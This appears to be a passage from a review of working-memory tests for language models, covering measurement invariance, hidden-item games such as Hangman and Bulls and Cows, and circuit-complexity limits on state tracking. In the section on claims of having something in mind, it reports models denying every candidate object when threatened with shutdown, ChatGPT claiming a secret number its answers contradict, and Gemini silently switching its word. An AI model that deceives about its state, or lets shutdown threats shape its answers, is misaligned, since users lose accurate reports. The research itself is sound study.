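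To check whether their method could detect such categories, Hou and colleagues also simulated models whose scores cluster as strongly as people's. In 97 of 100 simulations, the psychological categories did at least as well as 95% of the random groupings. The method would therefore probably have detected categories as strong as the human ones, but weaker ones could still exist.

The results also complicate the idea that language models have strong memory but weak control. Scores on the Stroop task, which requires naming a color while ignoring a conflicting color word, correlated with digit span at 0.44 in models but only 0.06 in people, so at least one link between span and control was stronger in models. In a go/no-go task, the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never responded when they should have held back, while people failed to hold back 21% of the time. But the same nine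 models made many more false alarms than people on ordinary n-back letters, so size does not bring every score closer to the human one.

### When a human norm applies to a model

A comparison with human norms assumes measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition:

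F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

F is the distribution of test scores x, w is the true level of the ability, and v is the group. The condition is that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group.

Suppose a person's digit span equals their working memory ability plus noise, while a model gets 40 extra digits because it can copy from its context. A model that recalls 50 digits would then have an ability of 10. If every model got the same extra amount, correlations would still be meaningful, but comparisons with the human average would not. If the test had no connection to the ability in models, neither the correlations nor the comparisons would be meaningful. Forward span may be close to this last case, since every model in de Langis and colleagues' study scored about 100%.

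*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without invariance, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all. Most of the direct evidence comes from personality questionnaires. Dorner and colleagues (2023), as described in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), found that models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. The models' answers also lacked the five-factor structure found in people, even where the items within a scale looked consistent. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks and sometimes indicated the opposite.

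A memory test is less exposed to this, because a model cannot get a list of digits right by agreeing with it. But Hou and colleagues' digit span results suggest that invariance fails here too:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 digits forward | 33% | 75% |
| 3 digits backward | 96% | 61% |

If one ability determined both scores in the same way in both groups, the group that did better on one test should generally do better on the other. Instead, each group did better on one test. Some of the difference may come from the procedure, since people had to remember digits that had disappeared, whereas the digits stayed in the models' input, and nobody gave the text versions to people. This difference in procedure is itself a reason not to apply the human norm to the models.

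Human accuracy on operation span varies between studies. De Langis and colleagues put it at about 53%, well below all six of their models. In the study by Hou and colleagues, people averaged 76% and models 58%. Many of these models were much smaller than those De Langis and colleagues tested, and the deficit disappeared among models that could do at least half of the easiest lists. Whether language models beat people at operation span therefore depends on the models, the human sample and the scoring rule.

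### Scorecards based on human abilities

Two recent proposals would nevertheless measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, against a list of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed largely by analysing correlations between people's test scores. Each ability is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. On working memory, GPT-4 got 2 of the 10 points and GPT-5 got 4.

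GPT-5 gets less than half the points for working memory, even though much weaker models exceed human span. The main reason is probably that the two studies test different things. Hendrycks and colleagues divide working memory into textual, auditory, visual and cross-modal parts, and the visual part includes answering questions about long videos, so a model with perfect recall of text could still get a low score.

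Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and 0% on storing new long-term memories would get 9 points from the two together, even though it might be unable to retain anything between sessions. Reynolds prefers to treat general intelligence as a cluster of properties, an idea closely related to the standard for natural kinds that Gomez-Lavin applied to working memory.

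Psychologists separated the ten abilities on this list because people's scores group that way. If models' scores group differently, a working memory total may combine abilities that are largely unrelated in a model. The total could still be a useful record of which human tasks a system can do, but it would not measure a single strength or weakness that explains the system's other results.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also has ten abilities, but working memory is not one of them. Memory, attention and executive functions are listed separately. Testers would give private tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the share of people the system outperforms on each ability. Some of these tasks do not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google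 announced a contest to design tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps, which include attention and executive functions.

Burnell and colleagues list construct validity as one of three main sources of uncertainty in the scores, and they want people and systems to take each test under the same conditions. This is hard to arrange for working memory. Leaving the list in view would mean the test no longer measured people's working memory, and removing it for both would leave the model with nothing to attend to unless it had taken notes.

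The framework also tests whole systems, including their built-in tools, and measures only what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes a model look more intelligent when it has better tools, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. A system that can run code can reverse a list of any length, so its backward span would mostly measure whether it wrote a program to do so.

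## Tests in which the remembered item is never written down

The items in n-back and digit span stay visible to a model throughout the test. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests therefore measure how models use their context rather than their working memory, and that a proper test needs an item that never appears in the text. They tried to measure latent state persistence, which means keeping a chosen but unwritten item fixed over several turns.

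### Thinking of a number from 1 to 10

Their simplest experiment begins with an instruction to the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, followed by a fixed reply that it has done so. The researchers then ask whether the number is 1. In separate runs with the same opening, they ask about each number from 2 to 10, with 200 runs per question.

Suppose that the model fixes a number x before it sees the question, and answers honestly. It then says "yes" to the number i only when x is i, so:

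P("yes" to i) = P(x = i)

Since x must be one of the ten numbers, the ten probabilities on the right add up to 1, and so must the "yes" probabilities, even if the model picks some numbers more often than others. Someone who picks 7 half the time, and 3 and 8 a quarter of the time each, would say "yes" to those numbers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and never to the others.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of runs, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The other seven numbers together added 15.5 points, for a sum of 1.085. With 200 runs per question, the sampling error of this sum is about 0.06, so it is compatible with 1. Most of the 17 models were nowhere near that:

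| Sum of "yes" rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4o (November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Just above 0 | QwQ 32B (0.005), o4-mini (0.030), Llama 3.3 70B (0.045) |
| Clearly between 0 and 1 | o3-mini (0.205), Llama 3.1 70B (0.465), DeepSeek-R1 (0.640) |
| Near 1 | Llama 3.1 8B (0.980), GPT-4o (August 2024, 1.085), Llama 3.1 405B (1.195) |

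The published sum for the remaining model, o1-mini, is −0.005, which must be a misprint because a sum of probabilities can't be negative.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never settled on a number. They think the models with sums near 0 almost always said "no" because any single guess is probably wrong. This is plausible, but the sum alone cannot show it. Let h be the probability that a model says "yes" when asked about its own number, and f the probability that it says "yes" to any other number. For ten numbers, the sum is h + 9f. A model that always says "no" gets 0 whether or not it has settled on a number.

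A bias toward "yes" has the opposite effect. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when it had to choose from three numbers, 0.92 with seven, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty. Changes in how often it answers "yes" could explain all four sums, and the good result with ten numbers was probably luck.

A sum of exactly 1 would not prove that the model had committed to a number either. The model could pick a number only after receiving the question, without regard to the number asked about, and answer "yes" if the two matched. Its "yes" probabilities would still add up to 1, even though it had not picked a number when it claimed to have one. One question per conversation can't detect this, so the better tests use several.

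### Contradictions in longer games

In Huang and colleagues' yes-no game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer questions about it, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. A run ends when the model contradicts itself, meaning that no object fits all its answers, or after 250 questions. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and GPT-4o mini after about 41. Only 27 of GPT-4o's 200 runs reached 250 questions without a contradiction.

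The researchers attribute the contradictions to the lack of a fixed hidden object, but their own control casts doubt on this. When they told GPT-4o its object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 runs, compared with 173 without the reminder. Forgetting the object can't explain those 158 failures. More than half of them involved density or hardness, where the right answer can be unclear, such as whether a guitar is harder than a brick. When the researchers also gave GPT-4o the correct rankings, it still failed in 145 runs. The game seems to test mostly whether a model can make many comparisons without a mistake.

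Another test uses a number trick. The model is instructed to think of four numbers, repeat the list to get eight, move some of them around, and set the first number aside. After more moves and removals, one number is left, and it always equals the one set aside. The trick works because repeating the list creates a second copy of each number. The copy of the number set aside is at the end of the list, and the remaining steps never remove it.

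Without written steps, Llama 3.1 405B named two equal numbers in 26% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 13%, while the other models that attempted the task stayed below 6%. Among models that write long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 100% of runs, o3-mini in 97% and o4-mini in 36%. But these models could have picked four numbers after the last question and worked through the trick in writing, so their success doesn't show that they held any numbers in memory. A model could also pass by answering "7" twice, and about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

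### Hangman with and without private notes

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that is harder to pass by luck. The model hosts a game of Hangman, in which it thinks of a word and a player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation into several branches. They ask for the word in one branch, and in each of the others they ask whether it is a particular candidate. The five candidates all fit the game so far, and one of them is the word the model revealed. To pass, the model must say "yes" to that word and "no" to the other four.

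They also tested a medical training exercise, in which the model has a hidden illness in mind and a student asks about symptoms. Each setup had 50 runs per model:

| Task and setup | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public chat only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
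| Diagnosis, public chat only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Diagnosis, earlier reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Diagnosis, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

After each turn, the system called the model again to update private notes that the player could not see. In one run, the notes listed the secret word ("puzzle"), the remaining lives and the guessed letters. They usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the number needed to keep all the earlier reasoning.

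Notes worked less well when the model had to decide when to update them. In Hangman, Qwen3 32B passed 92% of the time when the updates were automatic but only 12% when it chose when to make them. Its poor diagnosis scores probably have a different cause, since Baldelli and colleagues found that it tended to reveal the illness in the public chat.

Four existing memory systems for AI agents, which store and retrieve facts from past conversation, scored at most 14% on Hangman. They saved the rules and the player's guesses, but they couldn't save the secret word because the model had never written it in the conversation.

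### What the architecture rules out

A model might still hold an unwritten choice in its activations. As it generates text, it caches vectors computed at earlier tokens, and later tokens can attend to them. If the model chose 7 while processing "think of a number", those vectors could in principle make the 7 available to later tokens.

However, the cache cannot carry a random choice that isn't in the text. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the cache's contents depend only on the text and the model's fixed weights. Chance enters only when the system samples a token, and that token becomes part of the text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) likewise describes generation as a process in which the current state and the sampled token together determine the next state. So if two conversations have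 the same text up to the reply "DONE", the model cannot have chosen 3 in one and 8 in the other.

It could have chosen 7 in both, though. Nothing in the transformer architecture prevents a model from deriving a number from the exact wording of the prompt, keeping it in the cached vectors and using it to answer every later question. A player could not easily guess the number.

Baldelli and colleagues offer a proof that rules out unwritten secrets that vary between identical chats, but not every unwritten secret. Suppose that two words still fit the public chat, and the player guesses a letter that is in only one of them. The model's reply depends only on the chat, so it is the same whichever word is the secret, and it can't be right for both. This argument assumes that either word could be the secret after the same chat, which isn't true of a program that always plays "planet". That program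 would answer every guess correctly, even while other words still fit the chat.

Models playing Hangman choose some words more often than others, and GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" most often. It would have passed without private memory if it had always used "planet", but it passed only 12% of the time. The architecture therefore did not force most of its failures. More likely, the model was never trained to settle on one word and answer accordingly.

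Two studies suggest that training can help models retain an item they never write down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models secretly choose one of ten numbers, then asked them after each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, which number they had chosen. The reported number changed at least once in nearly every game, even with random sampling turned off for most of the models. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 14B to keep its answers close to its first one cut the rate of changes from 37% of turns to 14%, although the number still changed at least once in 95% of games. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to learn one secret word and give hints about it without saying it. The secret is in the weights, so it can last through any conversation, but the model can't pick a new one for each game.

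Luo and colleagues describe the changing answers as drift in the model's internal goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may never have chosen a number, because each new question changes the text and may change which number the model favours. To test this, Shkolnikov told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Their later answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability and the drift almost vanished.

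These models can easily keep one item once it is in their context. Their failure to keep an unwritten item doesn't suggest a small capacity, as failing 3-back might, because the item most likely never existed. How much a model can work out between written steps is a separate question, because the result of a calculation follows from the text and needs no random choice.

### Private reasoning in deployed systems

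Models that write hidden reasoning before they answer can pick a word there, but the system may discard the reasoning at the end of the turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues saw what looks like an example in Gemini 3. The summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY. On the next turn, the player guessed the letter A, and the summary gave the word as JUNGLE. Gemini replied that there was no A.

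Some newer systems keep the model's reasoning between messages. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, software that uses Claude receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with each new message, so that Claude has the full context. Users see at most a summary. This gives the model a private place to write a number, but it may not use it. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude can skip the reasoning for a simple request, and "think of a number" is a very simple request. A developer who edits earlier parts of a conversation may also have to let the system drop the affected reasoning, including any number written there.

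Huang and colleagues regard written reasoning as a way around the missing ability, much as a calculator gives people correct answers without making them better at arithmetic. That is fair if the question is what a transformer can do alone. But if working memory means holding an item briefly and using it, a model with private notes does that, and Hangman scores measure the model and its notes together. The open-book objection is also only partly right about n-back. Visible letters do make it a test of retrieval, but models still make retrieval errors that are worth explaining.

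### When a model says it has something in mind

Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice on Bulls and Cows in November 2026. In this game, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. The 27,216 possible numbers are few enough for a program to check after every answer which ones still fit.

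ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in all five games. Its early answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, but by turn 7 at the latest, no number fitted all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the player guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted at least four of its answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account are a small sample, but one such contradiction is enough to show that ChatGPT did not correctly score every guess against a fixed number.

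Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that the host had a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host without one. For each guess, it picked a random number that fit its earlier answers and replied as if that were its secret. It never contradicted itself, and a simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against an honest host. Another simulated host chose its answers to keep as many numbers as possible in play. It was just as consistent, but the average game took 8.37 guesses.

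Treating contradictions as lies can also be a mistake. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) count a model as deceptive if it denies every possible object across copies of the same 20 Questions game. Their output format made the model write down its chosen object on every turn, so a model that denied every object was denying one it had written down. None of the three models did this in the ordinary game. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. But GPT-OSS 20B also typically denied every candidate in Baldelli and colleagues' tests, which involved no threat and no written choice, so answering "no" each time may have been the most accurate response available.

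Asking the model directly is not a reliable check either. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all played along with Hangman, then said they had no stored word when Baldelli and colleagues questioned them. But the researchers had asked them to admit this if they couldn't see the word in the conversation, so the models may just have been agreeing. Models' explanations of their choices are also unreliable. When Shkolnikov added a randomly sampled choice to the conversation and asked for the reason behind it, the models gave reasons that fitted that choice.

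A claim such as "I've thought of a number" is therefore little evidence that a number exists. Better evidence would be a private record in which the model wrote the number before the questions began. Likewise, when a medical student practises on a simulated patient, there is a fixed illness to diagnose only if the model recorded one beforehand.

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a way for users to check that the number hasn't changed. Separate software picks the number, stores it out of the model's reach and scores the guesses. Before the first guess, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the number combined with some random data. At the end it reveals the number and the random data, and the user can confirm that they produce the same fingerprint, which a different number would not. This keeps the number fixed, but the model doesn't know it until the game is over.

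## What a transformer can compute without written steps

A model that answers immediately has to compute the answer in a single forward pass, which has the same number of layers however long the question is. Computer scientists have derived limits on transformers from this fact. Unlike a human memory span of four or seven items, these limits depend on how many steps of a calculation must be done in sequence, not on how many items the model has available.

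### Shuffling five balls

State tracking means working out the current state of something from its starting state and a series of changes. In theorists' usual example, five balls sit in five numbered cups, someone reads out a list of swaps between cups, and the task is to say where each ball ends up.

The order of the swaps matters. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 3. The same two swaps in the opposite order move it to cup 2.

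Following the list one swap at a time takes eight steps for eight swaps. Combining shuffles is quicker, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, which we can work out before we know where any ball is. In the table below, the five digits for each shuffle give the final cups of the balls that started in cups 1 to 5, so a swap of cups 1 and 2 is 21345.

| Stage | Shuffles left to combine |
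|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 12435, 12354, 52341, 14325, 12543, 21345 |
| After round 1 | 31245, 12534, 54321, 21543 |
| After round 2 | 51234, 34512 |
| After round 3 | 23451 |

Each round combines neighbouring pairs. The first two swaps take the ball in cup 1 to cup 2 and then to cup 3, so their combination starts with a 3. In the final result, every ball has moved up one cup, except the last, which has moved to cup 1.

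The pairs within a round don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough parts can combine them all at once. Eight shuffles take 3 rounds, 1,024 take 10, and about a million take 20. A network is deep enough if its depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. A network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list, unless there is a faster method nobody has found.

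### TC0 and NC1

Theorists compare neural networks with circuits of simple gates whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length. A gate can read any number of inputs at once, and threshold gates can check whether at least k of them are 1. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length, for example as its square or cube. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) informally describes TC0 as the problems that extremely parallel computation can solve.

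In NC1, each gate reads at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can count as a threshold gate does. The shuffle problem is in NC1 too, because the method of combining pairs solves it within these limits.

A transformer falls within TC0 because each of its layers needs only a fixed depth of gates. Threshold circuits can compute the sums and divisions in attention in constant depth, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. A longer input makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper.

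The first proofs of this kind covered simplified forms of attention, according to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026). In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal extended the TC0 limit to ordinary attention in models where the number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the input length. *LED* (2026), a paper on another type of language model, gives a tighter limit for transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, placing them in AC0, which is like TC0 but without threshold gates.

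### Why it takes five objects

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the five-object shuffle problem is NC1-complete. This means that it is in NC1 and that a very simple procedure can rewrite any other NC1 problem as a list of shuffles. A fast method for shuffles would therefore give a fast method for every NC1 problem.

The rewriting works because shuffles can imitate the gates of a circuit. For example, if P = 23451 and Q = 31524, doing P, then Q, then undoing P, then undoing Q gives 35214, which moves every ball. Without P and its undoing, Q and its undoing cancel, and every ball ends up where it started. The same happens without Q and its undoing. So if one condition decides whether P and its undoing are in the list, and another decides the same for Q, the balls move only when both conditions are true, as in an AND gate.

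The combined shuffle also moves the balls around a single loop of five cups, as P and Q do, so it can serve as P or Q in the next gate once the cups are renumbered. Each level of gates makes the list about four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length.

With four balls or fewer, the trick fails after at most three levels because the do-and-undo pattern then always returns every ball to its place. Mathematicians call such systems of shuffles solvable, and their state tracking problems are in TC0.

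If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers must fail the five-object problem on some long lists. If one could solve the problem at every length, the problem would be in TC0, and so would everything else in NC1, which would make the two classes equal. Merrill and colleagues showed that the same applies to following a chess game from the start and end squares of each move, because a fixed series of moves can carry out any shuffle of five pieces. Ordinary chess notation, which also names the piece, may be easier to follow. Python code that swaps the values of variables has the same structure as the shuffles.

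### Whether the two classes differ

The separation of TC0 and NC1 was still a conjecture in November 2026, when *Applicative theories can count* listed it as an open problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes it as widely believed but unproven. Merrill and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

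This could change quickly, since AI systems settled many old problems in the field in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science up to early October, but does not include this separation. In November, AI produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of polynomials by how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute them. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

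If the two classes turned out to be equal, the argument that transformers can't track shuffles would fail. Transformers still might not be able to track them, because TC0 is only an upper limit on what transformers can compute.

### Three tasks that look alike

A psychologist could use n-back, a running total or a series of shuffles to test working memory, because in each a person has to keep something in mind and change it with every new item. In a single forward pass, the three are quite different jobs:

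| Task | What the answer depends on | What the model has to do | Is fixed depth enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | One earlier item and the current one | Find the item and compare | Yes |
| Running total | All the items, in any order | Add them up | Yes |
| Shuffles of five objects | All the items, in their exact order | Combine them in sequence or in rounds | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Gong showed with small models that two layers are enough for n-back. An attention head can help compute a running total by giving every position the same weight. It then outputs the average of the numbers, which can be multiplied by how many there are to get the total. Averaging doesn't work for a sequence of shuffles, because the result depends on their order.

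The three tasks have something in common for a system that reads one item at a time and has a small store. After each item, the system replaces the last n letters, the total or the arrangement with a new version. People plausibly work roughly this way, which would make "updating working memory" a sensible category for them. A transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the tasks mostly lack this similarity for it.

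He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on tasks that require remembering the same amount but differ in how much order matters. Each task had 60 possible states. In one, the model added numbers and started again from 0 on reaching 60. In another, it combined shuffles of five objects, using only the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. With 128 items and no written steps, models got the totals right but scored at chance on the shuffles, about 1 in 60.

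This is good evidence that the human category of working memory groups together things that are separate in a transformer. People might also find shuffles harder than sums, but a limit on storage alone would not explain perfect scores on one task and chance-level scores on another with the same number of states.

A third task complicates the explanation. It also had 60 states and depended on order, but it was of the solvable kind, so a circuit of fixed depth can do it. Training did not find such a solution, and the models got only a quarter of the answers right. They worked out the part of the state that doesn't depend on order, which left four possibilities, and guessed among those. In these experiments, whether order mattered predicted failure better than the circuit class did.

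### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, a model can write down the arrangement of the balls after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap at a time. The number of layers no longer limits how long the calculation can be. Given enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation.

A transformer needs a fair number of written steps to compute anything outside TC0. *LED* notes that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input leaves the model within TC0, because there are so few possible chains of that length that a wide circuit could check them all at once. This is consistent with the three rounds for eight shuffles, because a round produces many results in parallel, whereas a token holds only one.

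He and colleagues asked what happens to a trained model when someone takes its chain away. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Running a transformer a fixed number of times amounts to such a circuit. So if a researcher replaces the chain with filler, random tokens or a repeat of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, whatever its training. For long lists of the 60 five-object shuffles, the ceiling is essentially chance. (This must assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, since a fixed-depth circuit could otherwise get every answer right.)

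That statement is stronger than the older one, which implied only that a model fails on some lists. It also covers models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, as long as the number of hidden steps stays fixed. Filler tokens don't help either, because they add width to the computation but not depth.

In the experiments, models trained to write each intermediate result scored 100% at every length from 8 to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, and chance was 1.7%. They also trained models to answer without a chain and measured how far into the list each could keep track:

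| Layers | Shuffles tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The last figure is close to the longest list tested, so it may understate what eight layers can do. The table is the study's best evidence that depth sets the limit, because these models had learned to do the task without written steps.

He and colleagues say that all their results match the theory, but several have a simpler explanation. Without their chain of written steps, the four-layer models fell to chance even on lists of 8 shuffles, although the same architecture can track about 30 without a chain. They failed because they had learned to rely on the chain, not because they had reached the limit on what four layers can compute. Models trained to write only every second result also stayed at chance, although four layers can easily combine two shuffles between written steps.

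The results for ordinary language models are similar. On lists of four rotations of an object, Qwen3 32B got 62% right with a full chain of thought and at most 3% without one. But without one it did equally badly on the two tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can solve, and a list of four is too short for a limit on long inputs to matter. The experiment therefore shows that this model needed its chain of thought, but not that every transformer would.

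### Models with a literal store

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, which is a store in the ordinary sense, unlike a transformer's context. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so the state can easily hold the current one, and Merrill and colleagues point out that a single recurrent layer can follow shuffles of any length. But because the state has a fixed size, the network has a real storage limit, as in Gong's n-back tests of small recurrent networks.

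State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, look like recurrent networks. At each token they update their state h by the rule

h(new) = A × h(old) + B × x

where x is the input and A and B are tables of numbers (matrices). After many tokens, the effect of the first one depends on the product of all the A's since. In S4, A is the same at every step, so the product is just a power of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the input but is diagonal, which means that it multiplies each number in the state by its own factor. Multiplying factors in a different order gives the same product, so these steps can't directly represent shuffles, for which order matters.

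Fixed-depth circuits can compute the matrix products that S4 and Mamba use to update their states. Merrill and colleagues used this to prove that both models are also in TC0, and called their state an "illusion". In their experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned to combine shuffles with a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network needed one layer. A state-space model also learned the task with one layer when the matrix that updates its state was full and depended on the input.

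Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β controls how strongly the model changes what it has stored along k. At β = 1 the model erases that part of the state, which makes room for a new value, and at β = 2 it reverses that part's sign. Reversing the sign can swap two stored values. Suppose two cups hold the numbers 7 and 3, so their sum is 10 and their difference is 4. If k stands for the difference between the cups, reversing its sign changes the difference to −4 and leaves the sum at 10, so the cups now hold 3 and 7. A version that limits β to 1 can't make this swap in one step.

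*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares these designs at four levels of difficulty. At the first level, variables keep constant values. At the second, they receive new values, as in the tests of overwritten values. At the third, an amount is added to a variable's current value, as in a running total. At the fourth, variables swap values. The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000.

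Transformers did not generalize reliably to longer sequences at any of the first three levels, and they never fully learned the fourth, even at the lengths used in training. Gated DeltaNet generalized perfectly at the first three. It learned the fourth at the training lengths, and the version with β up to 2 generalized to sequences about ten times as long. Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, did about as well as their recurrent part. In theory, attention adds nothing to state tracking here, because Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can express every problem with a finite number of states.

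A model may fail to learn a solution that its architecture can express. A hybrid model with 7 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining performed at chance on swaps at every length, as did a comparable transformer.

### How much attention can carry

Another line of theory limits how much information can move between parts of the input and ignores depth. Tobias Schnabel and colleagues proposed the main model of this kind, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), in 2025. As Altabaa and colleagues describe it, the text is split in two at any point, and the model must answer the question using limited information from the first part. It can use all of the second part, but from the first it gets only a summary of a bits, computed without access to the second part, and b tokens, which attention selects based on the second part. A task is easy if some fixed a and b are enough for every input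 length and every cut.

A transformer can easily look up one item in a list, because attention can pick out that item. Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros is hard for it, because its summary of the list has to include a count, which takes more bits as the list grows (about 10 bits for a list of 1,000 digits).

The bandwidth model therefore ranks the difficulty of the three memory tasks differently from the circuit model. N-back is still easy, but an unlimited running total is hard for the same reason counting is. Shuffles of five objects are easy because 7 bits are enough to identify one of 120 arrangements and the model allows unlimited computation on each side of the cut. The circuit model treats running totals as easy because it ignores how much information has to cross the cut.

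Unlike the TC0 limit, the bandwidth limit has not been proved to apply to transformers, and its predictions are wrong on some simple tasks. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers to determine whether a list has more ones than zeros. Models trained on lists of at most 32 digits still worked on lists of 256, although the bandwidth model classes the task as hard. The researchers also found that transformers couldn't learn parity (whether the number of ones is odd), even though it needs only a one-bit summary.

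### What the bounds leave open

Parity is also in TC0, so neither theory explains why it is hard. The most likely explanation is that training can easily miss the solutions. Changing any single digit changes the answer to a parity question, and earlier work by Hahn and Rofin found that solutions to such sensitive tasks occupy very small, isolated regions among a transformer's possible parameter values. The models trained by He and colleagues did learn a closely related task, computing totals that restart at 60, probably because they were given the correct running total at every position during training and not just the final answer.

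Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks, and no theory fitted all the results. TC0 did especially badly at predicting what language models can do with reasoning turned off. The five models tested could reliably solve only two of 17 tasks at the largest size, and TC0 matched the outcome on four. It rules out only the two hardest tasks, so most of the failures were on tasks it allows, such as retrieving an item from a list by its number.

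Predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. A circuit limit is therefore a fairly reliable warning about long inputs, but a given model may still fail at a task within the limit.

The limits also don't apply to any particular fixed length, for which a large enough network could even store every question with its answer. The parallel method handles a thousand shuffles in 10 rounds, and many language models have dozens of layers, which may well be enough. If such a model loses track of five balls after 20 swaps, it has more likely failed to learn that method than reached the limit of its depth.

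## State-tracking experiments

Many language models make mistakes on tasks much easier than following 20 swaps, such as applying three changes to a starting number. Test scores measure how often this happens. Researchers have to study a model's internals to find out whether it keeps a running state and loses track of it, or never keeps one.

### Adding up points

In *WMIP*, a separate study from *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on lists of changes to three people's points. In one item, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2, then Leo loses 3. The model must give Leo's final total, which is 15 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 12.

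Each model was instructed to give only the final number and could write at most 16 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly one number and that number was right. None of the models used a reasoning mode.

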